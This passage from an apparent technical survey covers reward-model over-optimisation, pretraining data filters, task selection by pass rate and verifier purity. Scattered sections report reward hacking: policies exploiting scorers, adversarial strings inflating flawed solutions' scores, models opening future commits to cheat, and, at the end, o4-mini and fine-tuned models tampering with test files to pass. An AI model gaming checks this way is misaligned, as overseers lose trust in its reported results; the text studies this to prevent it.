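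Tests on fixed text revealed little about whether the policy would exploit a scorer in training. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork scorer's scores by only 0.02 on average. The team also searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, such a string raised the small Skywork scorer's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. It failed against the Qwen scorer, but the policy still exploited that scorer in training. The set-up was harsh, since a small policy could earn little reward by solving AIME problems correctly.

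### Step scores as a fallback

Step scores may be safer when used only where verdicts give no information. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and turns to a process reward model only when every attempt fails. Before training, a 1.5-billion-weight model failed every attempt at 46% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset, and one pass through the training data lowered this only to 40%.

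In such a group, each token gets the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. VeriGate then normalises these sums within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. Summing rewards a step for leading to good later steps, and normalising cancels the effect of any habit that raises every score for a problem equally. A policy could still gain from padding, since extra steps increase the sums for earlier ones.

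The table gives the average scores on six maths tests, calculated from the team's results.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only (GRPO) | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdicts only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 | not run |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| The same, only when every attempt fails | 26.7 | not run |
| VeriGate's method on every group | 21.7 | not run |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

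Restricting when the scores apply made the largest difference, raising the smaller model's average from 10.0 to 26.7 without changing how the scores were combined. The gain over using verdicts alone is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are relative, and the absolute gains are 3.0 and 1.6 points. Over two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, and the larger model's gain on AIME is one more problem solved out of 30.

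The method also relies on the scorer where the scorer is least accurate. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets, which contain more of the problems that trigger the fallback.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises too hard against a reward model trained on people's preferences. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller proxy models on its labels.

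As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed these curves:

best of *n* attempts: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. This β is not the weight of a KL penalty. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 0.63 when we choose the attempt the proxy scores highest out of 12. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt out of about 1,400 is no better than picking one at random. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

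Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score, though a reward model learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at about the same distance. A KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner, without improving the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

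*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

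√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors, so a developer should let the policy drift further only as the data grows. Returns to data are very low on this formula. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion weights, but a 70-billion-weight model again stood in for people.

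A larger reward model isn't always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and a model with 20 billion weights did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit.

### Denser feedback without hand-made scores

A policy can also get feedback on every token from another model's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own attempts, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes the probability it would have given to each token. The signal for a token is

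log π(token | teacher) − log π(token | policy)

Suppose the policy starts its list of primes with 1. It gave that token a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The mistaken token therefore receives a signal of −3.7. A reward based only on the final answer would have penalised every token equally.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which itself learned from verdicts on its answers. A lab training its strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher, so distillation mainly transfers skills that another model already has.

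Training can use error messages in place of a separate teacher. When a program crashes, the error message usually names the line and the fault, but a pass/fail reward discards this information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter and colleagues show the policy the message and compute the probabilities it would now give to the tokens of its attempt. They use these as the teacher's probabilities, so the method needs no stronger model. It outperformed reinforcement learning from pass/fail rewards alone on programming, science and tool-use tasks. On hard problems with only pass/fail feedback, it found solutions as reliably as repeated sampling did, but needed only about a third as many attempts.

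The method works only if the model can interpret the message, and it passes on any faults in the tests. In the pylint task that OpenAI audited, an error message would reveal the function name that the hidden tests required, so the model could learn to satisfy the unfair test much sooner than it would from pass/fail results.

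## Filtering text for pretraining

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model sometimes produces, and those depend largely on the text it was pretrained on. A quality filter, the rule or classifier that decides which texts enter the training set, therefore affects what the model can later learn from checkable tasks, even though it selects pages without checking them against any task.

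### From web page to training text

Most large training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and kept 3.8 trillion, which they named DCLM-Baseline. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, kept 15 trillion tokens. Both teams tested their choices by training models on the resulting text.

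The first step is to extract the text from each web page's code, which also contains menus and adverts. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions of pages, but they retain much of this clutter. When Li and colleagues used a stricter extraction program, a model with 1.4 billion weights scored 24.1 instead of 20.7 on CORE, an average over 22 tests where 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect. Extraction can also lose formulas, so *Nemotron-H* (2025), which describes a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, used a method that preserves mathematical content.

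The next step is to filter pages with simple rules. FineWeb blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and removed repetitive ones. To find more rules, it computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse collection and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. The three resulting rules that did best in tests delete a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

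Deduplication removes copies. FineWeb's program splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If they share a fraction *s* of their sequences, each number matches with probability *s*, so the program detects the pair with probability

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% for documents that share half their sequences, 77% for three-quarters and almost 100% for nine-tenths.

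Removing more copies isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots of the web together, starting with the newest, but this hardly improved the trained model. In a snapshot from 2013, this kept only the 10% of text that later snapshots didn't repeat. A model trained on that text did worse than one trained on the text that had been removed, because the remaining pages contained more adverts and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, treats copies as an indirect sign of quality and repeats widely copied documents between 3 and 10 times.

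These steps remove most of the archive before any quality classifier makes the final selection. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, started with 5.4 billion archived records. Address filters, extraction and rules reduced them to 731 million, or 14%.

### Building a quality classifier

Rules based on line lengths and punctuation can't detect an incoherent argument, so *CuraWeb* (2026) follows its rules with a model that scores each document's writing, coherence, completeness and safety. It drops documents that score below the threshold on any of the four, which reduced the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

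Li and colleagues used a much simpler classifier, fastText, which classifies text by its words and word pairs. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 documents chosen as good examples from about 200,000 drawn at random from web pages that had passed the rules. They then scored every page with it and kept the top 10%.

The choice of good examples made a large difference. The table shows results for models with 7 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing gives a score of 25%.

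| Good examples | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |

The MMLU scores are too close to guessing to separate most of these options, but the first row is clearly ahead on CORE. Its good examples read like answers to questions, and the tests also involve answering questions. In a comparison on smaller models, fastText scored 30.2 on CORE, compared with 28.6 for asking a language model whether each page was helpful and 27.5 for no classifier. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality helped little in identifying useful training text.

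Some pipelines mix in hand-picked sources as a last step. Replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and papers raised the CORE score by 2.2 points for C4, an older web collection, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. A good enough filter can apparently make hand-picked sources unnecessary for doing well on these tests.

Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2.6 trillion tokens of filtered web text, mathematics and code. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much computing. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the filter's success. When the team deleted the MMLU questions it could detect in the training text and repeated a smaller training run, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. But training on the filtered web text worked less well for code and mathematics, which the team attributed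 to its focus on language understanding.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings and used it to rate all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

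In tests with a 1.7-billion-weight model, this filter raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The filter's small model reproduced Llama's keep-or-drop decisions with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82%. This score doesn't measure whether Llama's ratings were right.

The gains came with a narrower range of text, as the classifier favoured education and history over business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on unfiltered FineWeb were better at predicting text from Reddit and from a collection of African American English on Twitter than those trained on the filtered text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a similar finding, that classifiers may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language.

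### What the score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, which first appeared as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, question whether such classifiers find text that resembles the good examples. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

*p*(good) / (*p*(good) + *p*(web))

where the two terms are how common such a document is among the good examples and on the web. Suppose that worked physics answers make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, while news reports make up 10% of both. The physics answers score 0.95 and the news reports score 0.5. A strict filter then keeps the physics and drops the news, even though news is five times as common among the good examples. The score rewards text for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for resembling the good examples.

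The team trained models with 350 million weights on text selected using different good examples and thresholds. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. But it often made the models worse at predicting the good examples, sometimes worse than a model trained without the filter. This decline was mostly on good examples that looked like ordinary web text.

The team also used a filter to build a large "good" collection, then trained a second classifier on that collection and used it to select text. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8% on ARC-Easy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the collection. The second selection kept only the top 1%, while the first kept 20%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of filtering twice.

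In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues shuffled the words in some documents to make the text worse. Training on the cleaner versions usually improved predictions, even on the more damaged ones. Training on text with higher classifier scores had no such general advantage. They conclude that the scores mainly capture style and subject, which happen to suit common tests. In their revised paper of June 2026, they recommend using filters to remove bad text in bulk and advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset.

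One reply is to define the quality of text by its effect on a model. *MiniCPM4* (2025) assumes that text which improves a model during training will also make good examples for a classifier. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, others train a model to predict how close a page is to the evaluation tasks. Both approaches make the classifier's target more explicit, but they turn the chosen tests into a proxy reward. A filter tuned to multiple-choice questions may discard text that would have helped a model write a long proof or work on a software project.

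### Mathematics, code and rewritten text

Rules written for prose can remove much of the text that teaches mathematics and programming. For example, five of the six lines in the faulty Python function for adding up primes, from the discussion of weak tests, are shorter than 30 characters. FineWeb's short-line rule would delete a page that contained only this function or a correct version of it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that commonly used filtering rules would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens from its web pages on science, code and mathematics. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the unique text in the training set. Beam's developers therefore sort pages by subject and filter each subject differently. Some of their rules for code delete a page that breaks them only if its quality score is also low, and they apply no quality classifier to mathematics.

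Combining classifiers can also keep useful pages from being filtered out. *Nemotron-H* describes sorting Common Crawl text into five quality levels with three classifiers, which together found a larger and more varied set of good pages than one would. Training on a high-quality subset gave an MMLU score 5.6 points higher than training on DCLM's text. The full collection has four times as many unique tokens as DCLM, and training on it gave roughly the same accuracy. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), the paper on this collection, attributes part of the improvement to relying less on hand-written rules.

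The same group has a language model rewrite existing pages, for example as questions and answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it applied five rewriting prompts to pages in the second-highest quality level and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares 7-billion-weight models trained on different parts of the earlier collection. Rewritten text alone gave an average score of 60.6, and a mixture of good original pages and rewritten questions and answers gave 61.3. Rewriting can produce usable text, at least for these tests, but a rewritten page gives the model another way to learn the same facts and may repeat the original's mistakes.

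Developers also change the mixture during training. The Allen Institute for AI first trained *Olmo 3* (2025) on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic documents, code and other text. For mid-training, it used 100 billion tokens that combined the best of the earlier text with many maths, code and question-answering tasks. Mid-training can give a model practice on tasks that are too rare on the web for any filter to find many examples.

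### Filtering against repetition

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, and training on that many tokens from DCLM-Baseline would take about four passes over the dataset.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition costs by training over 400 models. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes were worth less and less. The team fitted this formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

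*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant of about 15. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and can keep 10%, half or all of them. The table applies the formula to two training budgets, with all amounts of text in trillions of tokens.

| Text kept | Passes, budget of 10 | Worth in fresh text | Passes, budget of 40 | Worth in fresh text |
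|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1 trillion) | 10 | 7.8 | 40 | 14.9 |
| Half (5 trillion) | 2 | 9.8 | 8 | 33.0 |
| All (10 trillion) | 1 | 10.0 | 4 | 37.2 |

The formula treats all text as equally good, so the strict filter's text must be of higher quality to make up the difference. With a budget of 10 trillion tokens, it must be worth roughly a quarter more per token than the looser filter's text, and with 40 trillion, more than twice as much. The smallest set can never be worth more than 16 trillion fresh tokens, however often the developer repeats it. The true limit may be lower, because some models in the experiments got worse during 44 passes, which the formula doesn't predict.

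Developers working with languages that have less text already have to choose between filtering less strictly and repeating the text they keep. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept 10% of its Arabic text and had to copy it ten times to fill a training run of 103 billion tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that the best filter depends on how many samples are used in training. They trained models that match images with captions, starting from 128 million pairs. A filter that kept 10% of the pairs raised average accuracy by 7.5 points when training used 128 million samples. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered pairs gave better results because the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times by then. Image-caption models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so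 this threshold can't be applied to language models.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a similar test on language models. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually predicted text from three other collections better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million weights, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking four of the filtered versions.

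Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the team had shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can keep such junk separate from good text and still learn which words occur together. They expect false statements that look like good text to do more harm. A model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would probably learn the wrong capital. Consistently wrong verdicts do similar harm in reinforcement learning. In a small search of Common Crawl for facts from four MMLU subjects, documents supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as those contradicting it.

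Dropping filters is still far from practical. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens unfiltered would beat training on text filtered by one standard set of rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolated this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. But as compute grows, looser filters should start to outperform stricter ones well before that point.

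### The cost of testing a filter

A programmer can check a new software test by running it on a known solution, but to check a filter, its builders have to train one model on the filtered text and another on the alternative, then compare them. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. That would cost about $160,000 at the $2 per hour that *Olmo 3* uses in its estimates. Applying the finished FineWeb-Edu classifier to 15 trillion tokens took only 6,000 GPU-hours.

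Li and colleagues offer tests of five sizes. The smallest takes 26 H100 hours, or about $52, and the largest takes 7,300 hours, or about $14,600. Budgets therefore limit how many ideas a team can try. *Nemotron-CC* tested only one way of combining its classifiers because time and resources were limited. Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports better results than FineWeb-Edu's method but calls the comparison inconclusive, because the two filters used different language models to rate the text.

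Small models can reduce the computing needed to test filters if they rank the filters in the same order as large models do. Li and colleagues compared ten methods at several model sizes. Results for models with 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with results for models with 6.9 billion, and the correlation was 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that training data usually affected small and large models in similar ways, even when the large ones used 175 times as much computing, though the agreement sometimes failed when the small model was much smaller. *DataDecide* (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 different selections of text to study how well small models predict the results of large ones.

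Training settings can also change how selections of text rank. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-weight models on DCLM's text and on a version with more duplicates removed. DCLM's text produced the better model at one learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, but the worse one at a slightly higher rate. The team recommends testing with a very low learning rate. Across 23 selections of text, this raised the correlation between the small models' rankings and those of carefully tuned 1-billion-weight models to over 0.95. Leading models are far larger, so the method still needs testing at their scale.

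Small tests have two further weaknesses for a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning. Short runs rarely repeat text, so a filter that is too strict for the final run can perform best in them. Small models also often perform no better than chance on mathematics and code, as *Olmo 3* notes, so a developer can't use them to tell which filter helps most with those skills. The paper introduces substitute measures that detect progress earlier.

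Testing how a filter affects reinforcement learning would require pretraining a model on each version of the text, then running the same reinforcement learning on each model. Penedo et al. and Mohri et al. evaluated their models straight after pretraining, and Li et al. stopped at instruction tuning. Their results show which text improves the base model, but not how much of that improvement remains after reinforcement learning.

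## Selecting tasks and worked solutions

Developers filter data again after pretraining, when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning and worked solutions for fine-tuning. By this stage a verifier can grade the model's own attempts, so developers can select data using those grades as well as features of the text itself.

### Removing faulty tasks

A task can't teach the right thing if its answer key is wrong or if it has no answer, for example because a diagram is missing. Duplicates give one problem more weight than the others, and copies of test problems in the training data inflate later test scores. Some tasks contain their own solution. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a model can cheat on a coding task by opening future commits, which are later versions of the project that include the fix.

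*Act Wisely* (2026) describes a two-step filter for training a model that uses tools and works with images. A judge model first drops tasks with damaged images or unclear questions. The policy then attempts each remaining task eight times, and the developers keep only the tasks with both successes and failures.

A task that a model never solves may be too hard, or it may be broken. Most of the never-solved tasks in the SWE-Gym audit were broken. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is acceptable only if a person has done a "blind solve", meaning they solved the task without seeing the reference solution.

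### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The two rules are similar, since 64 attempts at a task with a 2% pass rate usually include a success. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can help the model learn to solve the harder ones. The same person suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. These recommendations are practitioners' opinions rather than experimental results.

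DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, filters during training by dropping every group whose attempts all get the same reward, because such a group gives no signal. But *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that this wastes compute, since the policy has already generated the discarded attempts. The table shows how much is wasted with groups of eight.

| Pass rate | Groups with mixed results | Attempts per usable group |
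|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 70% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

At a 70% pass rate, almost every group is still usable. The argument for retiring a task at that point is that the model has less room to improve on it than on a harder one. The table also shows that a single test with eight attempts, as in *Act Wisely*, would discard 85% of the tasks that just meet the interviewees' 2% minimum pass rate.

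Some methods save compute by predicting pass rates from earlier results, and many of them favour tasks with a predicted pass rate near 50%. The predictions go out of date as the policy improves. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), a selector used past results to pick tasks and then checked them again with the current policy. Most of the tasks that failed the second check had become too easy.

### Why difficulty is hard to measure

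A task's pass rate also depends on the model and the token limit. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), switching to another model moved 32.3% of problems between the never-solved, sometimes-solved and always-solved groups. Raising the limit for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 16K to 64K tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many of them had only needed more tokens.

Chance adds further errors. A model with a true pass rate of 10% on a task will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 1,023 maths problems were hard for a small model, meaning that it solved them at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems labelled hard in at least one of two rounds of measurement were labelled hard in both. The team estimated that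 raising this overlap to 90% would take 242 attempts per problem.

Chakma and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that some hard problems are unlearnable even though the policy occasionally solves them. In their own runs, the policy improved on these problems about a third as fast as on learnable ones. The earlier study's rule had also excluded 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one training run. Chakma and colleagues gave a model 128 attempts at each of these, and it solved 116 of them at least once. A developer who permanently deletes tasks after a few failures will therefore lose many that the policy could have learned from.

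### Experiments on difficulty

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) had each model attempt the GSM8K training problems five times, then trained it with GRPO on the easiest, middle or hardest 10%, or on a random 10%. Every run used the same number of updates and the same number of attempts per problem. The table gives the gain in test accuracy and the share of training steps with mixed results.

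| Problems used | Qwen3-4B: gain | Qwen3-4B: mixed | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 points | 3.7% | 36.5 points | 20.9% |
| Middle 10% | 26.7 points | 24.5% | 39.4 points | 42.0% |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 points | 34.1% | 40.3 points | 55.2% |
| Random 10% | 29.5 points | 19.0% | 39.4 points | 39.3% |

The hardest problems worked best. Across all models and selections, the share of mixed steps explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains. Random problems helped Qwen3-4B more than middling ones despite producing fewer mixed steps, so that share doesn't explain everything. For Llama, which started from a much lower score, the choice of problems hardly mattered. The team also reports that hard problems were the only selection that helped Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, but the difference was one question out of 15.

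*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) seems to contradict this result. In its experiments, two Qwen2.5-Math models gained most from training on the medium-difficulty problems in a maths collection. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, so adding the hard problems reduced the gains.

The disagreement arises largely because "hard" means different things in the two studies. In the 2026 study, a hard problem was one the model failed in all eight trial attempts. The hardest tenth of GSM8K still consists of grade-school problems, and Qwen3-4B got mixed results on them in a third of its training steps. The results of both studies therefore favour problems that the policy sometimes solves.

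The 2026 study also found that training on a single hard problem sometimes lowered the model's test score below its starting point. On one geometry problem, the model gave the answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the checker accepted it. GRPO gives rare successes the most weight, so it strongly reinforces a lucky guess on a hard problem.

The best selection also depends on what the developer wants to improve. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training only on hard problems was slower than training on all problems but gave a higher pass@128 on those the base model couldn't solve. Easy problems produced larger weight updates, which the researchers think biases training on a mixed set towards them. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports nine runs, which combined three difficulty levels with groups of 4,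 8 or 16 attempts. Larger groups lowered pass@256 after training on easy problems and raised it after training on hard ones. A developer who wants reliability on familiar tasks can therefore use easier problems than one who wants to extend what the model can solve at all.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also reduce how many tasks a developer needs. In *Learning from Less* (2026), training on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty gave the same test accuracy as training on 500 easy ones. The task was simple and the number of updates was fixed, so the fivefold reduction may not hold elsewhere.

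### How many accepted solutions are correct

Rejection sampling needs a different kind of selection. The quality of the resulting training set depends on its purity, the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

Let *p* be the pass rate, measured by true correctness, and let FP and FN be the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability *p*(1 − FN), and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)FP. The purity is the first probability divided by their sum:

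purity = *p*(1 − FN) / [*p*(1 − FN) + (1 − *p*)FP]

The table applies this to a checker with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives.

| Pass rate | Correct and accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong but accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

Attempts that pass the same checker are much less likely to be correct on harder tasks, because more of the attempts it checks are wrong. The checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, about 95% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 5% of attempts are correct, that figure falls to about 49%.

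A published precision figure therefore applies only at the pass rate where it was measured. A checker with 99% precision at a 50% pass rate has 84% precision at a 5% pass rate, even if its error rates stay the same. Error rates often change too. If the checker in the table rejected 49% of correct solutions, as some judge models do on the hardest problems, its purity at a 5% pass rate would fall from 49% to 35%.

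Reducing false positives raises purity far more than reducing false negatives. At a 5% pass rate, halving false negatives raises purity only to 50%, while halving false positives raises it to 65%. Reaching 95% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.25%. A false negative mostly wastes computing power, since the model has to generate another attempt.

An average over the whole training set can hide the problem. Suppose a developer samples equally from tasks with pass rates of 50% and 5% and keeps every solution the checker accepts. Overall, 87% of the kept solutions are correct, but about half of those for the harder tasks are wrong. The easier tasks also supply 91% of the correct solutions. If the developer instead keeps the same number of solutions for every task, the harder tasks get more weight, but the share of correct solutions falls to 72%.

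### The ceiling on repeated sampling

The purity also limits how much a system can gain by making many attempts and submitting one that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer after *N* attempts at one task:

purity × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

Here *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. For the checker above and a task with a 5% pass rate, *s* is 9.25%. The chance of submitting a correct answer is 30% after 10 attempts and levels off at 49% by 100. By then the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 99%, but the system can't use the verifier to determine which one.

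In practice, finding a correct answer is much easier than recognising it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeatedly attempted problems from MATH, at least one attempt was correct for 98% of them, but a majority vote among the attempts chose the right answer for only about 43%.

If the verifier gives a score instead of a yes or no, the developer can raise the threshold for acceptance. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how far this helps. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers. If both shrink towards zero and the first stays *L* times the second, the accuracy can't rise above

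*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

With a 5% pass rate and an *L* of 50, the ceiling is 72%. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more and more attempts leads to the same limit. The ceiling disappears only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one.

*L* is the slope of the verifier's ROC curve near zero false positives. An ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Accuracy with few attempts depends on a different part of the curve, so it doesn't show where the ceiling is. When Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges on GSM8K, both gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but their results diverged as the number of attempts grew.

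Adding judges can even lower the ceiling. Iyengar shows that a majority vote does this when it raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor than the true-positive rate. Suppose a vote raises the true-positive rate from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%. At a 5% pass rate, purity then falls from 49% to 45%. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote would accept them too.

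More attempts can also do net harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the best number of attempts with imperfect tests was at most three, even when computing was free. The verifier soon accepts correct answers to most easy tasks, so extra attempts go to the remaining tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The same happens when a developer keeps sampling until every task in a fine-tuning set has an accepted solution.

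Dorner and colleagues connect this ceiling to reinforcement learning. They assume a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same response, and a penalty for drifting from the base model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy produces exactly what rejection sampling would accept, so its accuracy equals the purity. A wrong response that the verifier always accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so further training doesn't favor the correct one. Random errors don't impose this ceiling because they average out. Real training can end above or below this accuracy because it doesn't find the ideal policy and because learning on one task affects others.

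### Cheating inherited from worked solutions

A set of solutions can teach a model to cheat even if very few of them cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a coding task around a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers can tell which it did by checking the arithmetic.

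OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 190 of these (1.2%), o4-mini had cheated, although nobody had asked it to. The team fine-tuned other models on this set and then trained them with GRPO, using the test result as the main reward.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. The team then fine-tuned the other six before the same training. Of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

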